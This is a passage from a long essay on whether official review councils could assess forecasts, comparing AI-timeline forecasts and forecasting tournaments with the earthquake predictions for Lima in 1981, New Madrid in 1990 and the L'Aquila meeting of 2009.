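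The biggest reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is now progressing, from which the forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

The forecasters still used the model, but kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. These gave a median of February 2027. A council should have questioned this step, since less than 4% of the simulated futures matched, and a model that gave the present so low a probability may not describe the next year well. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations, which don't have this problem, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecast of very fast progress therefore doesn't depend on the model, though the exact year does.

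The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many forecasters were changing their views late because they hadn't believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, but he worries that some are overreacting. A council in mid-November could have reported that well-informed forecasters saw roughly even odds for 2027, that much of the recent change rested on evidence from one company, and that the next few months would test it.

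The AI 2027 team published four sets of forecast dates in 2026, while the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council has met to assess earthquake activity about once every two years. If a council had reviewed AI 2027 only once, in 2025, its answer would have been out of date by the following spring. A council would need to meet every few months, or review the method and the range of plausible dates and leave others to update the median.

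### The tournament of 2022

AI 2027 is one team's forecast. To find out which kinds of people forecast AI well, researchers have to ask many people the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity for the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

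By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
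| The score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying each column gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this treats the four outcomes as independent. They are related, because a better model raises all the scores at once. If the four carry only as much information as two independent results, the odds fall to 8 to 1, which is still good evidence that the AI experts understood their field better.

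Domain experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the machines captured 0.01 million. Some of the experts' success with AI may therefore come from enthusiasm for their own subject.

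Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, the members of both groups failed to beat a forecast of no change or a forecast that current trends would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still didn't beat the trend forecast. An AI council that can't beat a trend forecast on questions like these has little to offer on them.

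The longer-range answers look weaker. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and about a 21% chance that he would say so by 2050. AI experts gave 9% for 2030, but only five answered. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions differed, but Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent, which a panel would probably have noticed if it had to defend both numbers at one meeting.

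### A standing panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is the closest thing AI has to a standing panel of forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. Panelists answer five or six questions each month and explain their reasoning. Experts receive $2,000 a year, plus prizes under a proper scoring rule, and the project will run for at least three years.

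People choose whether to join, which could bias the panel. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Giving the under-represented groups more weight hardly changed the main results. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, so the mix of professions on a panel may matter less than people expect.

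LEAP also shows how a wording mistake can produce a misleading headline. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most panellists would choose something else. Outsiders, including titotal, did the job of a review council by pointing this out within days of publication. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its text, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* record.

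### Mathematics and money

AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that can take a mathematician days. When LEAP asked about it in mid-2025, AI's best score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%, while 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI reached about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

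Forecasters did even worse on unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems chosen in 2000, was about 2054. In September 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, the 20% implies a chance of about 5% by the end of 2026. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered, and the question requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a journal.

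AI appears to have solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal confirmation could take several years. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. It claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in its computer-checked proofs matched the original problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The median forecast in the survey of AI researchers was wrong by 28 years. One survey cannot discredit everything AI researchers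 think, but this was a poor forecast on a question close to their own work.

Forecasters who expected fast progress weren't necessarily more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
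| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so people were a little too cautious, but for revenue only 58% did.

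The revenue forecasts missed partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second. An official panel needs staff who check the starting figures before anyone forecasts.

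### Checking a scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Most of his own forecasts were also too slow. The original reports differ from his account in several details.

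| Measure | Todd's account | The original reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | He forecast 32% for the end of 2026 | LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | AI reached 53% by the end of 2025 | AI reached 33% shortly after the survey closed on 20 December 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most people expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI got there in April | The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. |
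| Share of work hours that AI assists | Most people expected 4% by the end of 2025, and it was 5.7% | LEAP had shown its panellists an old estimate of 2% as the starting point. The revised figure for 2024 was 4.1%. |

The first difference affects the size of Todd's error. If his 32% was for the end of 2025, he was 8 points too low, and if it was for 2027, he was at least 62 points too low. The FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If AI could not have scored on any of the faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old test was 58%, and a forecast of 75% could not have come true. Most of the errors probably didn't make a problem impossible to score on, but some of the jump from 40% to 94% may come from the corrections.

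The LiveCodeBench figures come from a hard section with only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. The median expert's 14% for 2026 meant two correct answers, 33% meant five and 53% meant eight. Progress was clearly faster than experts expected, but each problem moves the score by about seven points, so the test can't separate forecasters whose predictions were close.

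None of this overturns Todd's main finding, but his ranking of superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that by May the median superforecaster expected AI to do eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts had. They started too low and then revised faster, as good judges should.

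Todd's judgement of company leaders depends on how he scores them. He finds that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks a prediction as missed if the deadline passes, as the terms NEPEC set for earthquakes would. By September, one of the website's five settled predictions had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. A prediction that comes true a year late is still useful to an official planning for the decade, but not to one who had to act by the deadline.

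### Who should sit on a panel

AI specialists belong on a panel because in 2022 they gave two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters to the advances AI went on to make. They shouldn't be the only members. The researchers who expected a famous mathematical proof in 2054 were also specialists, and the results on the climate questions suggest that experts overrate their own technology. Superforecasters can counter that tendency, and the LEAP results suggest that they now follow AI closely enough to do so. The 2025 survey gives no reason to favour people with short timelines over those with long ones, so an official could appoint both.

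The panel also needs someone who can examine how a model works. titotal's most useful contribution was working out what an assumption implied, and forecasting scores don't measure that skill.

AI forecasters could take over some of the routine work. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the latest Metaculus contest, a gap that chance could easily produce. A council could have AI systems forecast every milestone and spend its meetings on the forecasts that members dispute. It couldn't rely on them for questions such as what a pause would achieve, because researchers don't yet know how well AI systems' skill carries over to conditional forecasts.

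Accuracy scores would be less useful for choosing council members to judge the risk of catastrophe. The institute divided the 2022 participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. A council made up of the most accurate quarter would therefore have disagreed about extinction much as the whole tournament did. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure, so the comparison could have missed a weak link. More questions will be settled in 2030, including the one on AGI, to which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and AI experts 9%.

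Disagreement about when AGI will arrive is almost as wide. In May 2026 LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Six months later the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance of something even more capable before 2028. A review council would do more good by asking each side what it expects to see by mid-2027 and publishing the answers than by averaging the two views, which would produce a date that neither group believes.

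## Does an official verdict calm the public? Lima 1981 and New Madrid 1990

A review council can be right about a forecast and still make little difference to what people do. NEPEC, the US council, rejected two earthquake predictions that had frightened large numbers of people, one for Peru in 1981 and one for the Mississippi valley in 1990. Neither earthquake happened, but fear lasted in both places until the predicted date had passed.

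### A great earthquake for Lima

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, in which the rock around a mine shaft shatters violently. Records from a mine in Idaho suggested to him that seismic waves slowed by 6% to 8% before a burst and that tiny cracks formed less often. He concluded that the same process precedes earthquakes on a larger scale. Earthquakes follow the same rules over a wide range of sizes, but Hough (2010) points out in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* that this doesn't link them to rock bursts if the two have different causes.

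In October 1974 an earthquake of magnitude 8.1 near Lima killed 78 people. Its aftershocks died away abruptly in November, and Brady took this as a sign that a much larger earthquake was coming. William Spence of the USGS studied the fault offshore and agreed that it could produce one, but the details of the prediction kept changing.

| Date of Brady's statement | What he predicted |
| --- | --- |
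| August 1977 | Magnitude 8.4 in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | Magnitude 9.2, give or take 0.2, in late October or November 1981 |
| April 1981 | Magnitude 8.2 to 8.4 on 28 June 1981, then magnitude 9 or more |
| Late June 1981 | The first earthquake on 10 July instead |

Leading USGS scientists found the prediction unconvincing by 1979 but did not attack it publicly. Robert Wesson of the USGS explained in an April 1980 letter that Peru really was at risk and nobody wanted to state that it would have no large earthquake in the next few years. The Peruvian public had already heard about the prediction in late 1979, and in February 1980 the president of the Peruvian Red Cross asked the United States for emergency supplies. The press learned that his list included 100,000 body bags.

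NEPEC finally held a hearing on 26 and 27 January 1981 in Golden, Colorado, in front of television crews. Brady had expected two days to explain his theory, but the chairman, Clarence Allen, gave him and Spence five hours. When Brady moved on to magnetic forces and equations that he compared to Einstein's, Allen stopped him because nobody on the council could follow. The next morning's Rocky Mountain News reported that the members had admitted they couldn't understand his mathematics, and quoted Paul Krumpe, a science adviser at the US government's foreign disaster office, as saying it "might as well be Einstein up there".

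On the second day the members pressed Brady for equations, and he wrote down a simple one in which a larger earthquake has a longer period of warning signs. The equation counted against him, because by his own account the signs had lasted about eight years before the 1971 earthquake near Los Angeles but only seven in Peru, where he was predicting a far larger earthquake. The council announced that it had "been shown nothing" in his data or theory to support the times, places and sizes he gave. It added that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day. That caution was wise, since a flat promise of safety can prove wrong, as one did in Italy in 2009.

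NEPEC's finding did not settle the matter, although in March The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* (1981) welcomed it and concluded that NEPEC had "laid that issue to rest". In April the US embassy in Lima asked John Filson of the USGS to visit, hoping he could calm people. He arrived on 25 June, three days before the first predicted earthquake. Property prices had fallen sharply, his hotel had about a third of its normal bookings, and every newspaper had a front-page story about Brady. Filson stressed that NEPEC had rejected the prediction, and the papers put that on their front pages too. The predicted earthquake did not happen on 28 June. Peruvian officials, who had wavered until then, rejected the prediction outright, and Brady withdrew it in July. Filson's reassurance and the uneventful day came so close together that nobody can tell how much the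 reassurance achieved.

Peruvians had good reason to doubt that American scientists had settled the matter by rejecting the prediction, since American scientists had also made it. Brady worked for one US agency and Spence for another, the one NEPEC advised. Spence withdrew his support only when the expected smaller earthquakes did not occur. Krumpe kept championing Brady within the government after the hearing.

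Historians of the episode disagree about how the scientists behaved. *The Politics of Earthquake Prediction* (Olson, Podesta and Nigg, 1989) presents it as an example of the hostility that established researchers often show to work that challenges their assumptions. Hough, a USGS seismologist who interviewed several of the participants, sided with the council. Her evidence on the science is convincing, because Brady's dates kept changing and he had published little that others could check. But the first book explains how the public can misunderstand experts who say they can't understand a theory. The experts may mean that it makes no sense, but an audience can easily take them to mean that it is too clever for them to follow.

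### Browning's date

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who lectured on climate, believed that tides could set off earthquakes. The Moon and Sun stretch the solid Earth slightly, most strongly when all three line up at new and full moon. Browning calculated when and at which latitudes this pull would be greatest, then looked for places at those latitudes where seismologists already expected a large earthquake. One was New Madrid, a small Missouri town near the centre of three great earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. He gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 there on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days.

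Three years later the USGS published an account of what followed, *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993). Its lead author, William Spence, had once supported Brady. The account shows that seismologists could easily test the prediction. The tidal pull on the predicted day would be 0.6% stronger than on 30 December 1982 and 0.7% weaker than on 19 December 1964, and neither date had brought a significant earthquake. Scientists at Memphis State University put the ordinary chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the region at about 1 in 60,000 for any two days. Browning's 50% was therefore 30,000 times the ordinary chance. Japan's weather agency issues its advisories for the northern Pacific coast at about ten times the ordinary chance.

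Browning owed much of his following to a claim that he had predicted the San Francisco Bay Area earthquake of October 1989. In a recording of his talk, he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world at about that time. The world has about 110 such earthquakes a year, so if they occur independently, any five-day period has about a 78% chance of containing at least one. The USGS catalogue lists no such earthquake anywhere between 25 November and 10 December 1990, so even that kind of forecast would have failed in December 1990.

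| Date in 1990 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 18 May | The Central United States Earthquake Consortium, a group of state emergency officials, asks NEPEC to evaluate the prediction. NEPEC declines. |
| 18 June | David Stewart, who directs an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, vouches for Browning's record in a memo that circulates widely. |
| 21 July | The St. Louis Post-Dispatch runs the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously". |
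| 20 September | The USGS asks NEPEC for a full evaluation. |
| 26 September | A magnitude 4.7 earthquake shakes the region. |
| 18 October | NEPEC's working group publishes its rejection. |
| 21 October | Two newspapers reveal that in 1976 Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake predictions. |
| 11 and 12 November | NBC broadcasts a drama about a disastrous earthquake in Los Angeles. |
| 3 December | No earthquake occurs. |

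NEPEC at first declined the consortium's request because it thought the prediction had no scientific merit. It had treated most of the 300 or so predictions sent to it since 1977 the same way, and some seismologists hoped that interest in this one would fade. The working group later wrote its report in less than two weeks. If it had started on the day of the request, the report would have appeared at the beginning of June, before Stewart's memo and the headline. The five-month delay came from the council's rule of choosing cases by scientific merit, whereas the consortium needed help because the prediction already had the public's attention.

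Reporters easily found and quoted scientists who rejected the prediction. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* remarks that no one who really understood earthquakes had expected this one, yet nearly every newspaper and television station in the region exploited it. In The Scientist's *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions*, the seismologist Max Wyss blamed journalists for not checking the forecast. Gever, in *Earthquake Rumblings*, objected to that charge but accepted that the press may have overplayed the story. The record partly supports both views. Reporters, not NEPEC, exposed Stewart's history with the psychic. But they had also built the story around him because he was the only person with suitable credentials who took Browning seriously, and this made a near-unanimous rejection look like a debate.

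### Why schools closed anyway

More schools announced closures after NEPEC's report than before it. On 3 December up to 40,000 pupils in Missouri missed school. The insurer State Farm had been receiving about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in the state, which fell to about 50 once the date had passed. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their policies.

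These figures don't show that people disbelieved the council. Many schools closed because they expected most pupils to stay away and their state funding depended on attendance. A superintendent who fully accepted the report would still have closed her school if she thought parents would keep their children at home.

The insurance purchases were often sensible too. The consortium's policy statement gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 to 7 in the region within 10 to 15 years, so it was reasonable for a homeowner to buy cover, even if Browning's prediction was a bad reason to do so. A council that judged its success by how calm people were would count that purchase as a failure.

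A rumour about Japan shows that even slight doubt can change behaviour. In 2021 the artist Ryo Tatsuki published a new edition of her comic *The Future I Saw*, which described a dream of a great disaster in July 2025. Some readers took the dream seriously because the first edition, from 1999, had mentioned a disaster in March 2011, when the Tohoku earthquake struck. Rumours gave the date as 5 July. On 13 June the head of the Japan Meteorological Agency called the prophecy a hoax and said that nobody could predict an earthquake's date, place and size. The rumour had spread widely in Hong Kong, and despite the denial, Japan's tourism organisation counted 33% fewer visitors from there in June than a year earlier and 37% fewer in July. Total visitor numbers rose in both months.

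Some of that fall came from airlines cutting flights, but the cost-loss rule explains why a denial could have so little effect. Suppose a family would lose $20 worth of enjoyment by going to Seoul instead of Tokyo, and values its safety at $10 million. Switching is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 500,000. Even if the agency's statement persuaded the family to lower its estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the family would still go to Seoul. A council can therefore expect to influence expensive decisions, such as evacuating a city or closing a factory, far more than cheap ones.

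The predicted disaster did not happen on 5 July. On 30 July a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to tsunami warnings along Japan's Pacific coast, which believers could cite as confirmation. Filson had worried about this in 1981, writing that if Brady could keep moving his date, he would eventually get a hit, and many people would then think his theories valid.

### What people thought before and after

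John Farley, a sociologist at Southern Illinois University, ran four telephone surveys in and around St. Louis, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston between October 1990 and May 1993. The Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) gives some of the results.

| Survey | Result |
| --- | --- |
| October 1990 (582 people) | 51% thought an earthquake "very likely" in the next 10 to 15 years |
| February 1991 | 34.6% thought so |
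| May 1993 | Fewer than 11% around St. Louis were "very concerned" about the risk, against 20% in Cape Girardeau and about 25% in Sikeston |

A sample of 582 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a fall of 16 points is too large to be chance if the second sample was of similar size. The fall wasn't justified, because the seismologists' estimate for the next 10 to 15 years didn't depend on Browning's tides and was the same in February as in October. People had apparently confused the two risks, and many became less worried about the real one when Browning's prediction failed. NEPEC had tried to prevent this by stating in its report that the long-term risk was real, but these people either didn't get the message or didn't remember it.

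The surveys provide less evidence about whether NEPEC's verdict changed anyone's mind. Farley began surveying in October 1990, eleven months after the first press reports and in the same month as the council's report. The series had no earlier survey for comparison, and no similar region where people had heard the prediction but not the verdict.

Researchers in Los Angeles had started sooner. In 1976 scientists announced that a large area of southern California had risen, which might be a sign of a coming earthquake. A team led by the sociologist Ralph Turner, with Joanne Nigg and Denise Paz, surveyed 1,450 adults in Los Angeles County in 1977 and then tracked how opinion changed. The ninth part of their report, *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, has a chapter on the false-alarm effect, in which people who have heard one failed warning pay less attention to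 the next. Researchers can measure this effect only if they start surveying people before the warning fails.

They also need to question the same people again, since an average can hide changes that cancel out. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that some people judged news reports about an earthquake prediction more believable over time, some judged them less believable, and others didn't change their assessment. If a third of people trust the news more after a false alarm and a third trust it less, a poll of the whole population could show no effect.

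Lasting gains in preparedness came mostly from rules and institutions. By 1998, residents were telling the emergency director in Cape Girardeau County that they had stopped storing food, and many had let their earthquake kits deteriorate. But new schools had to meet earthquake standards, state law required drills in high-risk areas, and local agencies trained more than they had in 1990. It is unclear how much Browning's prediction contributed to these gains, because the 1989 California earthquake had already led officials in the region to speed up their plans.

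### Timing, messenger and wording

Lima and New Madrid might seem to show that official verdicts don't work, but both verdicts came late.

| | Lima | New Madrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction reaches the public | Late 1979 | November 1989 |
| NEPEC rejects it | 27 January 1981 | 18 October 1990 |
| Time the public had already lived with it | Over a year | Nearly 11 months |
| Time left before the first predicted date | Five months | Six and a half weeks |

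A verdict five months before the predicted date came too late in Lima, where the story had already been running for more than a year. Spence and colleagues think seismologists should have started rebutting Browning as soon as coverage grew and continued until it ended. They propose that press officers watch for predictions that are gaining attention and alert their superiors, who would then assign two to four people to prepare clear material and ask a panel of experts for a rapid judgment.

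Their best evidence comes from Memphis, where the university issued a rebuttal in early July and included one with the preparedness kits it sent out. The writers had a "strong, but subjective" impression that people there were less agitated than elsewhere. One of them, Arch Johnston, directed the Memphis earthquake centre, so he was judging his own work. They also report that the city's Peabody Hotel, usually full at that time of year, fell to about 15% occupancy, and that organisers cancelled or postponed concerts and plays. Much of that loss may have come from out-of-town visitors staying away. Farley's surveys could have settled the matter if they had included Memphis, but the ones described in the Southeast Missourian did not.

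Seismologists also undermined themselves with their wording. They told reporters that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a damaging one is always possible near New Madrid. Both statements are true, but many people took the first to mean that Browning couldn't be right and the second to mean that he might be. Memphis State's figure leaves less room for confusion. "The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on those two days is 1 in 60,000, the same as on any other two days" makes clear that an earthquake is possible and that Browning's prediction doesn't make one more likely.

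Officials and businesses distributed hundreds of thousands of leaflets about earthquake safety, most of which didn't mention Browning. A family that received one in November could reasonably conclude that the authorities expected an earthquake. A government with an AI council would face the same problem if it published advice on preparing for job losses the same week a frightening forecast made the news.

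NEPEC had feared that reviewing a weak prediction would give it more weight. The New Madrid case suggests that silence is worse once the press is interested, but the hearing in Golden shows that the fear had some basis. The hearing gave Brady a public platform, with television cameras and a panel that seemed not to understand him. Browning's claims were instead addressed one at a time in a written report. A council could question a forecaster in private, as long as it published the questions, the answers and its reasons soon afterwards.

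### Whom people trust about AI

An AI council would have a harder audience in some ways. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, 56% of whom expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. If a council of AI experts called an alarming forecast unsound, many people might therefore see them as enthusiasts defending their own field. University researchers could be better messengers. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, which put them among the most trusted groups.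 However, trusting someone to develop or regulate AI is not quite the same as believing what they say about a forecast.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, in which some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't test whether an expert verdict would reverse this effect. People also answered shortly after reading, so the effect may not last.

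AI forecasts also lack a fixed date that would settle them, which is what ended both earthquake scares. People who waited for 3 December knew on 4 December that Browning had been wrong. A forecast of "10% by 2028, 50% by 2035" has no such day, so a council that judged it badly supported would have to keep explaining why for years. Short AI timelines also have many well-qualified supporters, while Browning had one scientist who took him seriously. Reporting a debate among experts misled readers in Missouri, but it would be accurate for AI. The council would have to explain how the experts divide and why, which is harder to fit into a headline than a rejection.

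### An experiment on AI verdicts

Before any government creates a council, researchers could test whether its verdict would change opinion. They would show people a published AI forecast and randomly assign them to one of five groups.

| Group | What they see after the forecast | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing more | The forecast on its own |
| 2 | A short verdict from a government council, the same day | Whether a verdict matters at all |
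| 3 | The same verdict a month later | Timing |
| 4 | The same verdict from a university panel, the same day | Messenger |
| 5 | The council's verdict with a probability and its reasons, the same day | Wording |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or 1,950 across all five groups. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 1,560 in each group, or 7,800 in total. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already surveys about 1,400 members of the public regularly. That is too few for all five groups, but enough to compare two or three of them for the larger fall, and the same people would be available for later rounds.

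As in the test of reviewers proposed after Parkfield, half of the forecasts should be sound. The researchers should mainly measure whether the verdict widens the gap between people's belief in the sound forecasts and their belief in the others. They could plant known flaws in some forecasts or use forecasts whose outcomes will be known within a year. People's behaviour can differ greatly from their beliefs, as it did among Hong Kong's travellers and Missouri's parents, so the researchers should also offer participants a choice that costs them something, such as giving up part of their payment to attend a course on new job skills.

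A survey can't reproduce months of news coverage, anxious neighbours and closed schools, so a pilot council would have to test the effect of its verdicts on real forecasts. Each time a forecast made the news, the council would write its verdict at once and toss a coin to decide whether to publish it after two days or after thirty. Pollsters would survey the public on the day the forecast appeared, a month later and six months later. The delay would do little harm for a forecast about the 2030s. With 20 forecasts, the trial would detect only a large difference between the effects of early and late verdicts. It would also depend on forecasters accepting the coin toss and on the verdict not leaking to reporters.

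## When experts reassure wrongly: L'Aquila

A council that rejects a weak prediction can leave people thinking they are safe. NEPEC was careful to avoid this when it rejected Brian Brady's predictions for Peru in 1981. The public in L'Aquila, Italy, heard a much more comforting message in 2009. Experts met there on 31 March to discuss a run of tremors, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged seven of the people at the meeting with manslaughter.

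### The swarm and the radon forecasts

Earthquakes had largely destroyed L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. A swarm of tremors began there in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports that the prosecutor later counted 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had set up four home-made detectors for radon, a gas whose levels he believed fluctuate in the 24 hours before an earthquake. He put his readings on a website and phoned people with predictions. He had published no peer-reviewed paper on the method, and the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting later found that he had made two false forecasts.

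According to Giuliani, civil protection officials cited him on 30 March for causing public alarm and barred him from making further statements. That same morning, the regional civil protection agency announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 shock hit the city that afternoon.

Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, then decided to send the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers on disasters, to L'Aquila. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes his call to Daniela Stati, the regional councillor for civil protection. He told her that officials must never announce that earthquakes won't happen. He also said that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy, so the big one would never come. He said he was holding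 the meeting "because we want to reassure and calm people".

The energy theory fails because small tremors release too little energy. An earthquake's energy rises about 32-fold with each step in magnitude, so one of magnitude 6.3 releases 10^(1.5 × 2.3), or roughly 2,800, times as much as one of magnitude 4. Bertolaso's hundred tremors would have released less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that followed. The clustering models also show that tremors make a larger earthquake more likely.

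### One hour on 31 March

Six scientists met at 6:30 p.m. with Bertolaso's deputy Bernardo De Bernardinis, the mayor and other local officials. They agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. When asked about a repeat of the 1703 earthquake, Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, called it unlikely in the short term but said that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better.

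Stati then asked whether she and the mayor should listen to the people who were spreading alarm. Barberi answered that no instrument could predict earthquakes. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would "allow me to reassure the public", and the meeting ended after an hour.

De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer, had recorded a television interview before the meeting. He said that the situation was normal, there was no danger, and scientists had told him the continuous discharge of energy was favourable. When the reporter suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, stations broadcast the interview after the meeting, so viewers could easily take it for the commission's conclusion.

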